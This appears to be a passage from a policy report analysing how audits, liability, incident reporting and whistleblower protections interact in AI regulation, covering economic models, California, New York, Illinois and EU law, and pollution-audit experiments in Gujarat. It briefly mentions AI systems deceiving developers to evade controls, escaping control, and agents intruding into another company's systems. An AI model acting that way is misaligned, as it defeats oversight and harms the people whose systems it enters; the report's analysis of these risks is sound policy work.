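Audits and a double penalty are complements. Together they reduce the chance of harm by 34.2 percentage points, while their separate effects sum to 27.2, because the penalty multiplies whatever evidence the audits produce. The effects of audits and incident reporting almost exactly add up, since each supplies its own evidence. Their combined effect is slightly less than the sum because customers monitor less as the product becomes safer. If audits and reporting were each three times as strong, either alone would cut the chance of harm to about 10% and both together would eliminate it. They would then be substitutes, because either one would leave little for the other to prevent.

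Liability adds to the seller's incentives in the same way as incident reporting if it follows directly from harm and doesn't rely on evidence the seller controls. Burnat and Davidson point out that existing law doesn't work quite like this. Even under the European Union's revised product liability rules, which don't require proof of fault, a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

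The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Burnat and Davidson also warn that outside audits can become proxy compliance when auditor and client both benefit from the audit looking rigorous. Such audits would achieve little in the model. Everyone in the model knows how risky the product is, so it cannot represent a seller who avoids finding out.

Two other recent models of AI companies leave out cosmetic effort. In both, the rule acts on real safety investment, so a company cannot satisfy it with paperwork. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it, and finds that a weak minimum standard can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition among the companies that adapt the AI model and bargaining over what they pay for it. The backfire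 effect then disappears and minimum standards raise investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the original developer out of the market. Tsoy covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes.

### When the threat of an audit leads to silence

A company that cares about its image can also respond to an audit by saying less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as publicising good environmental results while withholding bad ones. Their example is American electric utilities in a voluntary greenhouse gas programme that allowed companies to report only on their successful projects. The utilities reported cutting emissions that had actually risen.

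In their model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out clean or dirty. Its managers learn each result only with some probability. They can publish or withhold a result, but they cannot lie about it. If they publish one success and nothing else, an activist investigates and may punish them for concealing a failure, but they face no penalty if they publish nothing at all.

A stronger threat of punishment always reduces greenwashing, but its effect on openness depends on the company. Companies likely to be dirty tend to publish both successes and failures. Investors already expect them to be dirty, so a success greatly improves their image and admitting a failure does little harm. Companies likely to be clean, but with poor information about their own operations, tend to publish neither. Investors judge their silence less harshly because their managers may not know the results.

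Once the threat is strong enough to end greenwashing, a company with one success and one failure stays silent if its chance of a clean result is above

1 / (2 − θ)

where θ is the probability that managers learn a result. If managers learn half of the results, the dividing line is 67%, so a company with an 80% chance of clean results stays silent. If they learn 90% of the results, the line rises to 91% and the same company publishes both. Without the threat of an audit, it would greenwash in either case. The failure therefore becomes public only when the company faces audits and also has good internal information. By the strict test, the two are complements.

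But the company in the model has no reason to improve its information, because a manager who discovers a failure would prefer investors to think that the company doesn't monitor itself closely. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a new reason for governments to promote environmental management systems, which track a company's environmental impact. The AI equivalent would be a duty for developers to monitor their own models. A developer with a good reputation and a poor understanding of its latest system closely resembles the companies that go silent. The comparison has limits, because the activist in the model punishes only selective disclosure, not the bad result itself.

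### Choosing not to look

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to investigate risks, because whatever a company learns may later help a claimant. A developer might face a 10% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, with victims winning 20% of the time, so its expected payment is $2 million. A $500,000 internal test would allow it to halve the chance of an accident. If the findings stayed private, its expected payment would fall to $1 million, so the test would be worth running.

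A new law then requires the developer to report what the test finds, and claimants can use the report, which raises their chance of winning to 60%. If the developer runs the test, it now expects to pay 5% × 60% × $100 million, or $3 million, compared with $2 million if it doesn't. It therefore cancels the test, which would have cost $500,000 and prevented $5 million of expected harm. Without the reporting duty, liability would have led it to run the test.

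In the chain of discovery and proof, the same rise from 20% to 60% strengthened deterrence. It backfires here because the developer decides whether the evidence will exist. If claimants had a 60% chance of winning whether or not the developer ran the test, skipping it would cost the developer $6 million, while running it would cost only $3.5 million, including the test itself. Courts could narrow the gap in claimants' chances by treating a failure to test as negligence, and auditors could narrow it by running tests themselves. Legislators could require the test, or keep reports confidential, though confidentiality would make things somewhat harder for claimants.

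This arithmetic shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often companies act on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It points to signs of this in cyber insurance. *Catastrophic Liability*, by contrast, credits nuclear energy rules with preventing "strategic overlooking" of risks while making liability more predictable. Both accounts could be right, since nuclear regulators leave operators much less freedom to decide what to examine.

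### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee can sometimes reveal what a company has chosen not to record. Rewards make this more likely, but they may also attract invented claims. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models an employee who knows whether the company has broken the law and must decide whether to report the company. The employee receives a reward if the court convicts the company and pays a penalty if the court acquits it.

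If the reward is $1 million and the court reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a truthful report is worth making as long as the penalty is below $4 million. A false report is not worth making if the penalty is at least $250,000. Any penalty between those figures encourages only honest reports. If the court is wrong 40% of the time, the range narrows to about $670,000 to $1.5 million.

Retaliation makes the problem harder. With the less accurate court, an honest employee who expects to lose $600,000 in future earnings has no financial reason to report, even if failed claims carry no penalty. Kokotajlo risked more than twice that amount at OpenAI. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that severe retaliation requires larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports.

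False reports weaken deterrence because innocent companies also risk conviction. If the fine is $100 million and the court is wrong 20% of the time, a reported company that broke the law expects to pay $80 million. When employees report only guilty companies, obeying the law saves a company that $80 million. When they report every company, an innocent one expects to pay $20 million, so obeying the law saves only $60 million. If the court is wrong 40% of the time, false reports cut the saving from $60 million to $20 million.

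For this reason, Buccirossi and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as complements to measures that make courts more accurate. In their model the two are complements even in the strict sense, because no case reaches court unless an employee reports, so without reports even an accurate court deters nobody. Real regulators have other sources of information, so the connection is probably weaker in practice.

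The employee in the model knows whether the company is guilty, but an AI researcher may only suspect that a system is dangerous. If every unsuccessful claim were penalised, honest but uncertain researchers would keep quiet. A fuller version of the model partly addresses this problem with a separate trial on whether the employee fabricated the claim. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) favours rewards and argues that the number of false reports matters less than their chance of success. Whistleblower offices already sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year.

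Internal hotlines can undercut outside reporting. When senior managers are responsible for the wrongdoing, a report to the hotline warns them and lets them buy the employee's silence with money or a promotion. If the penalty for a failed claim equals the reward, courts are wrong 20% of the time and such a deal is easy to arrange, the reward would have to exceed the company's fine by a third to stop the employee from accepting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the sanctions it collects. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore advise against requiring employees to report internally before they can claim a reward. Under such a requirement, a company could make itself harder to catch by opening a hotline, which would also satisfy anyone who checks that it has one.

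## How the law links the levers or keeps them apart

In real cases, whether a claimant obtains a company's test results depends on rules of evidence and the wording of statutes, whereas economic modellers choose the outcome by assumption. The American statutes on frontier AI are so new that courts have had little chance to interpret them.

### How an audit enters a negligence case

In March 1928, two tugs each lost a barge of coal in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, on which its master could have heard the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, so the owner could say it had taken the usual precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind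 new devices.

Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. If most frontier developers commissioned outside audits, a developer that didn't would look careless. But even an audited developer could lose in court if the whole industry's audits were too shallow and the claimant could point to a better check that was available, as radios were for tugboats in 1928. Finding that check may be difficult, because many of the people who know about it work for the developers.

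Many American courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. California law presumes negligence unless the company rebuts it, and Illinois courts treat the breach as evidence of negligence. Obeying a statute is usually only a partial defence, because a jury may count it in the company's favour and still find that reasonable care required more. It is a full defence only where a statute expressly makes it one or where federal law displaces state claims, as in some drug cases.

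Texas has an intermediate rule, under which courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards. A claimant can defeat the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. A company that hides incidents from its regulator can therefore lose this protection. Under such a rule, reporting and liability could be complements in the strict sense, because a stronger threat of lawsuits makes honest reporting more valuable to the company.

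An audit can help either side in a later lawsuit. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical developer whose engineers switched off their monitoring software, hires a new auditor who asks about internal use and reports the problem. If Calder turns the monitoring back on, it can use the report as evidence of care. But if it does nothing and the model causes harm, the plaintiff can use the report as evidence that Calder's managers knew about the problem. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a company that ignores a warning may have to pay more than one that never received a warning.

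The rules of evidence only partly solve this problem. Neither federal nor California courts let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. But most federal courts that have considered the question admit the investigation report that led to the repair. Recording what caused a fault is therefore legally riskier for a company than fixing it.

Auditors may also face claims. NTIA asked whether they should be liable for faulty audits, perhaps with duties to the public as well as to their clients. In its comment, The Future Society objected that auditors cannot be expected to catch every novel risk, and preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors. Consumer law offers a precedent. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes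 its seal of approval. An AI auditor that feared such a suit would have reason to examine systems more carefully, but also to give weaker assurances in its opinion.

### What SB 53 passes on and what it holds back

SB 53 sends most of the information it collects to the state government, with the safety framework as the main exception. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Auditors, insurers and claimants can then check whether the developer follows its framework. Since failing to follow it violates the statute, an injured person could argue that the failure also creates a presumption of negligence.

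The legislature left developers to decide what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its framework vague, since the company is less likely to break a framework that promises little.

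A separate clause forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause connects several levers, because a leaked memo or a critical audit that contradicts a published statement could give the Attorney General grounds for a case.

The duty to report incidents depends on a narrow definition. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

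- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

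A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It must also arise from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

According to the Assembly committee, late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody got hurt. The definition also did not cover an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents into another company's systems in July 2026. When an event falls outside the definition, the reporting duty produces no information that could support the other levers.

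If an incident qualifies, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office and the Attorney General may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so the law allows a report to lead to public enforcement.

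California law gives people who might sue little access to incident reports. The reports are exempt from requests under the state's Public Records Act, as are employees' disclosures and the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers normally send every three months. The exemption doesn't stop a claimant who has already sued from demanding the developer's own copy through discovery. But someone who never learns of an incident has no reason to sue, and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to send incident reports to the developer's insurer or auditor.

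The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list omits outside auditors and the Office of Emergency Services. An older statute partly fills this gap by protecting any California employee who tells a government agency about a breach of the law. It helps less when an engineer wants to warn the office or an auditor about something dangerous but legal.

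An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a quick injunction. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The claim has its own discovery stage, so a dispute about a dismissal may bring out documents about the danger the employee disclosed.

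Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the complaints every quarter. The board would then find it hard to plead ignorance in court. The company doesn't have to forward the complaints to the state, but employees can go straight to the Attorney General. The act offers them no reward for doing so, but it avoids the requirement to report internally first, which Buccirossi and colleagues warned against.

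*AI Whistleblowing Law*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide, criticises the act for protecting only warnings about the routes to catastrophe it lists (Ganz and Koch, 2026). The guide also recommends protecting contractors and outside evaluators, and making clear that courts can compensate employees for lost equity. It cites self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

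The largest penalty for violating SB 53's safety and reporting rules is $1 million, less than two years of that pay, and only the Attorney General can seek it. According to the Assembly committee, earlier drafts had allowed penalties of $10 million, protected contractors and required independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A $1 million penalty alone cannot make reporting an incident worthwhile for a developer if the report would add $2 million to its expected damages.

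Victims cannot sue for these penalties, but the act preserves their rights under existing law, including the right to bring an ordinary negligence claim. A developer cannot defeat such a claim merely by showing that it complied with SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. That department already supervises insurers, so the agency that receives AI incident reports will also oversee companies that might insure against such incidents.

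The bill New York's legislature first passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also required developers to have safety plans in place before releasing a model. The final law has much lower penalties and lets developers publish the plans later.

Illinois was the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

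| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
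| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closes two gaps in California's law. Incident reports go directly to the Attorney General, who can sue over violations, and employees may take their concerns to the agency that collects the reports. The developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for an investigation to finish before reporting.

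The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report with redactions and keep the full version until five years after the model is withdrawn. The full version preserves evidence for future claimants, who may be able to obtain it through discovery, whereas the Attorney General has a right only to a redacted copy.

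The audit also covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks, public reports on models and summaries of internal-use risks. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident or whether its hotline works, unless the developer's own framework covers these matters. Yet the act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of incident reporting. As in California, the auditor is not on the list of people to whom an employee may safely disclose a danger.

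Even a report that reaches the right official may not stop a dangerous AI system. State AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but *The Law of Stop* finds that they give nobody the power to interrupt such a system.

### Whether incident reports should stay confidential

California's legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by saying that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before the developer has fixed it. Companies may also report more, and more frankly, if they expect their reports to stay confidential. But secrecy prevents victims from discovering why they were harmed and outside researchers from checking whether the state acted on what it knew.

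Laws in other industries protect candour while keeping the facts available to litigants. Federal law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can use the factual records its investigators compile. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analyses that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations, but leaves the original medical records open to discovery.

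California and Illinois do almost the reverse. They keep even the basic facts of an incident out of the state's public files, but any claimant who has sued can still obtain the developer's frank analysis. The developer still has a legal reason not to investigate, and most victims learn nothing. Publishing a short factual notice of each incident once the weakness is fixed, while protecting the developer's analysis from disclosure in lawsuits, would probably do more to encourage investigation and inform victims. Claimants would lose some useful evidence, but more victims would know they had a claim.

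Developers can also try to keep findings from claimants by having their lawyers commission the investigation, but this doesn't always work. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees. By the same reasoning, an audit that Illinois requires every year would be hard to keep from claimants.

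In 2015, a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation of its data breach that it had run for its lawyers, separately from an ordinary investigation. An AI developer could lawfully do the same by giving its auditor the ordinary file and keeping its most candid discussion of the danger with its lawyers. Privilege protects communications and lawyers' preparations but not the underlying facts, so the auditor could still ask for those facts, but only if it knew about them.

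### Safe harbours for audited developers

A California bill would have made an audit a nearly complete defence to liability claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original form of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers and users of a certified model would have had a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The certifiers would have needed plans for collecting developers' incident reports and enforcing whistleblower protections. On paper, the bill connected all four levers more closely than SB 53 does, but it would have removed most of the liability.

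Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that independent bodies could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Ball's proposal for private certification follows a similar logic, offering protection from some lawsuits as a reward for accepting oversight. Such a reward may be necessary if certification is voluntary and expensive.

The committee replied that greater trust from customers might be incentive enough. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the system's developer. Because only intentional misconduct would have made them liable, companies using certified models would also have had a reason not to examine those models. The committee also feared that certifiers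 would lower their standards to compete for clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that a company could already cite its compliance as evidence of care if the certifiers' standards were good, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims if the standards were bad. This objection is hard to answer because Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for barring lawsuits requires most approved designs to be safe, while these certificates would have confirmed only that a developer took heightened care and followed best practice.

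In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that contrary evidence could overcome. The presumption would have changed little in many cases, because a claimant alleging negligence must produce evidence of carelessness anyway. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions of the bill dropped the presumption.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" when someone sues over harm. This is essentially the rule of *The T.J. Hooper* applied to audits. Failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself, and no developer has to hire an auditor. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, the auditors it recognises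 as expert. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law creating a registry of AI auditors was enacted at the same time.

The wording makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but does not mention its result. A developer could therefore tell a jury that it had commissioned an audit even if the auditor had criticised the developer, though the claimant would presumably bring up the criticism. The software industry group BSA argued that California should first decide where independent verification is necessary. It feared that customers would come to expect a state-designated auditor even where other checks suited the case better.

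Safe harbours with other conditions already exist. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence to some data-breach claims if they maintain and follow a security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The company must prove this in court, so an auditor's certificate isn't conclusive. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence against state enforcement if they discover their own violations through testing. Of these designs, the Texas one deals most directly with companies that choose not to look for violations, but it protects them only from penalties under that act.

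### The European Union

European law connects more of the levers. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. It also covers some disclosures to the public, such as those about an imminent danger. Ganz and Koch don't recommend covering public disclosures in American laws, because there is no precedent for it there.

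A breach under the Directive includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, and some cosmetic safety fits that description. Whistleblowers still need a rule to cite, but the AI Act supplies several. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An employee can therefore report a developer for failing to disclose a serious incident. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model and can fine it for refusing, a power that American state agencies lack.

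The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove fault. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

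Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Evidence from an audit or a regulator that a system breached such a requirement in the AI Act could therefore help a victim win compensation. A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

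The Directive reduces the advantage of not investigating but does not remove it. A company can hand over only the evidence it has, so one that never ran a test has no results to withhold. The Directive also provides a defence for defects that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed, though member states may exclude it. In principle, this defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company's own ignorance is irrelevant. But if only the developer can study a frontier model in depth, what anyone could have known may be little different from what the developer knew.

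Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work at all. A business that loses money because an AI agent broke into its systems must rely on other laws. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier by allowing courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and by creating a presumption that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national law, and the evidence a claimant can obtain still varies between member states.

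## Field experiments and statistical studies of enforcement

The best evidence of how companies respond to enforcement comes from industries older than AI. The strongest is from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where economists changed the rules for some factories but not others.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants. The state's High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose the right to practise for false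 reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them only cursorily. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't acting on them.

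The team and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
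| Rechecks | None | Unannounced repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges carried out the rechecks, usually within two weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

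Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that 59% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while the auditors had reported only 7%. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. An invented figure just under the limit costs less than a real measurement and keeps the plant out of trouble. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

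The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

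More honest audits also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. In a summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues put the overall reduction at 28%.

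Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping them, because those plants had a record of violations and their other readings were also high.

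The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, and many of them remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported its pollution accurately.

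The audits changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely to follow, as one would expect if accurate audits and credible penalties were complements in the strict sense. But the researchers didn't vary the penalties, and the dirtiest plants also had the most pollution to cut, which could also explain the pattern. A test would need to assign heavier penalties to some plants at random.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them, but two results offer clues. When the accuracy bonus began, auditors working under the new rules reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise recheck there. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, a fixed fee achieves little if the plant can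 still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The argument is convincing, but they had too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and rechecks in January 2015 in response to their findings, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supported the research.

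Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired will have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's main remedy, rechecking, would also be harder to apply to AI, because two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer monitors its models well enough, while two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Rechecks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a safety test gives the reported score when someone else runs it.

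### More inspections, and both reforms together

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at 480 plants and left the rate unchanged at another 480. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant belonged to, so the experiment raised the chance of being inspected without changing the penalty for a given violation.

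Those penalties could be serious. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes one plant that the regulator inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the regulator issued a second closure order in May. The regulator let the plant resume work in June, after it had changed its production process.

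Even so, the extra inspections achieved little. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points from about 61%, barely distinguishable from chance. Shortly before the final survey, the regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations, which had no clear effect either.

The researchers suspect that the extra inspections did so little because they were random. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to pollute most. Half the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the worst may receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution. Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025), in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*,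 likewise conclude that better inspections deter more than frequent inspections or larger fines, at least when regulators are short of capacity and companies can game the inspections.

If an inspection is worth three times as much when the inspector has some idea where to look, then good tips, which whistleblowers could provide, should make inspections more effective. An AI auditor with a few weeks on site might learn more from one engineer's warning about an unmonitored model than from a random sample of the developer's files. This is a good reason to expect whistleblower channels and audits to reinforce each other, though neither Gujarat experiment involved whistleblowers.

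The two experiments overlapped. Of the 473 plants in the audit experiment, 117 had both the new audit rules and extra inspections, which makes it possible to test the strict definition directly for this pair of measures.

| Policy | Plants | Change in share of readings within the limit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120 | 0 |
| Extra inspections only | 120 | +3.7 |
| New audit rules only | 116 | +2.9 |
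| Both | 117 | +2.9 |

The estimates come from the supplement by Duflo and colleagues and also draw on 487 plants that didn't have to be audited. The test for complements gives 2.9 − 3.7 − 2.9 = −3.7, so the reforms were substitutes on this measure. Plants with both reforms did no better than plants with the new audit rules alone.

Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about −11 to +3, so the experiment can't rule out that the reforms are complements. The share of readings within the limit is also a poor measure of the audit reform's effect, because most of the reduction in pollution came from plants far above the limit. The supplement also gives results for looser thresholds, up to ten times the limit. The combined effect is again less than the sum of the separate ones, and the difference could again be due to chance. The reduction of 0.21 standard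 deviations can't show whether the reforms reinforce each other, because the researchers calculated it only from plants without extra inspections.

One would also expect audits and inspections to be substitutes, because both detect the same pollution. A plant that already expects an honest auditor has less to fear from an additional inspector. Better audits and heavier penalties would be a more promising pair, but neither experiment tested it.

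### Reviews of research on corporate crime

Experiments like these are rare, so other researchers have pooled many weaker studies. In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. The studies covered laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of treatments. Only the combinations consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment with a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study.

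Schell-Busey and colleagues conclude that a mixture of interventions will probably have the largest effect. They suggest that regulators inspect consistently and also cooperate with the industry or educate it. This supports using interventions together, but it doesn't show that they are complements in the strict sense.

Suppose that inspections alone reduce offending by 4%, fines alone also reduce it by 4%, and the two together reduce it by 7%. If each study has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a reviewer would correctly report that only the combination had a significant effect, because only its effect is larger than the margin of error. But the strict test subtracts both separate effects from the combined effect, which gives 7 − 4 − 4 = −1, so inspections and fines are substitutes.

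A meta-analysis can't settle whether interventions reinforce one another, because it mostly compares different programmes in different places. An agency that can afford several interventions may also be more competent than an agency that can afford only one, and that competence could explain part of the result.

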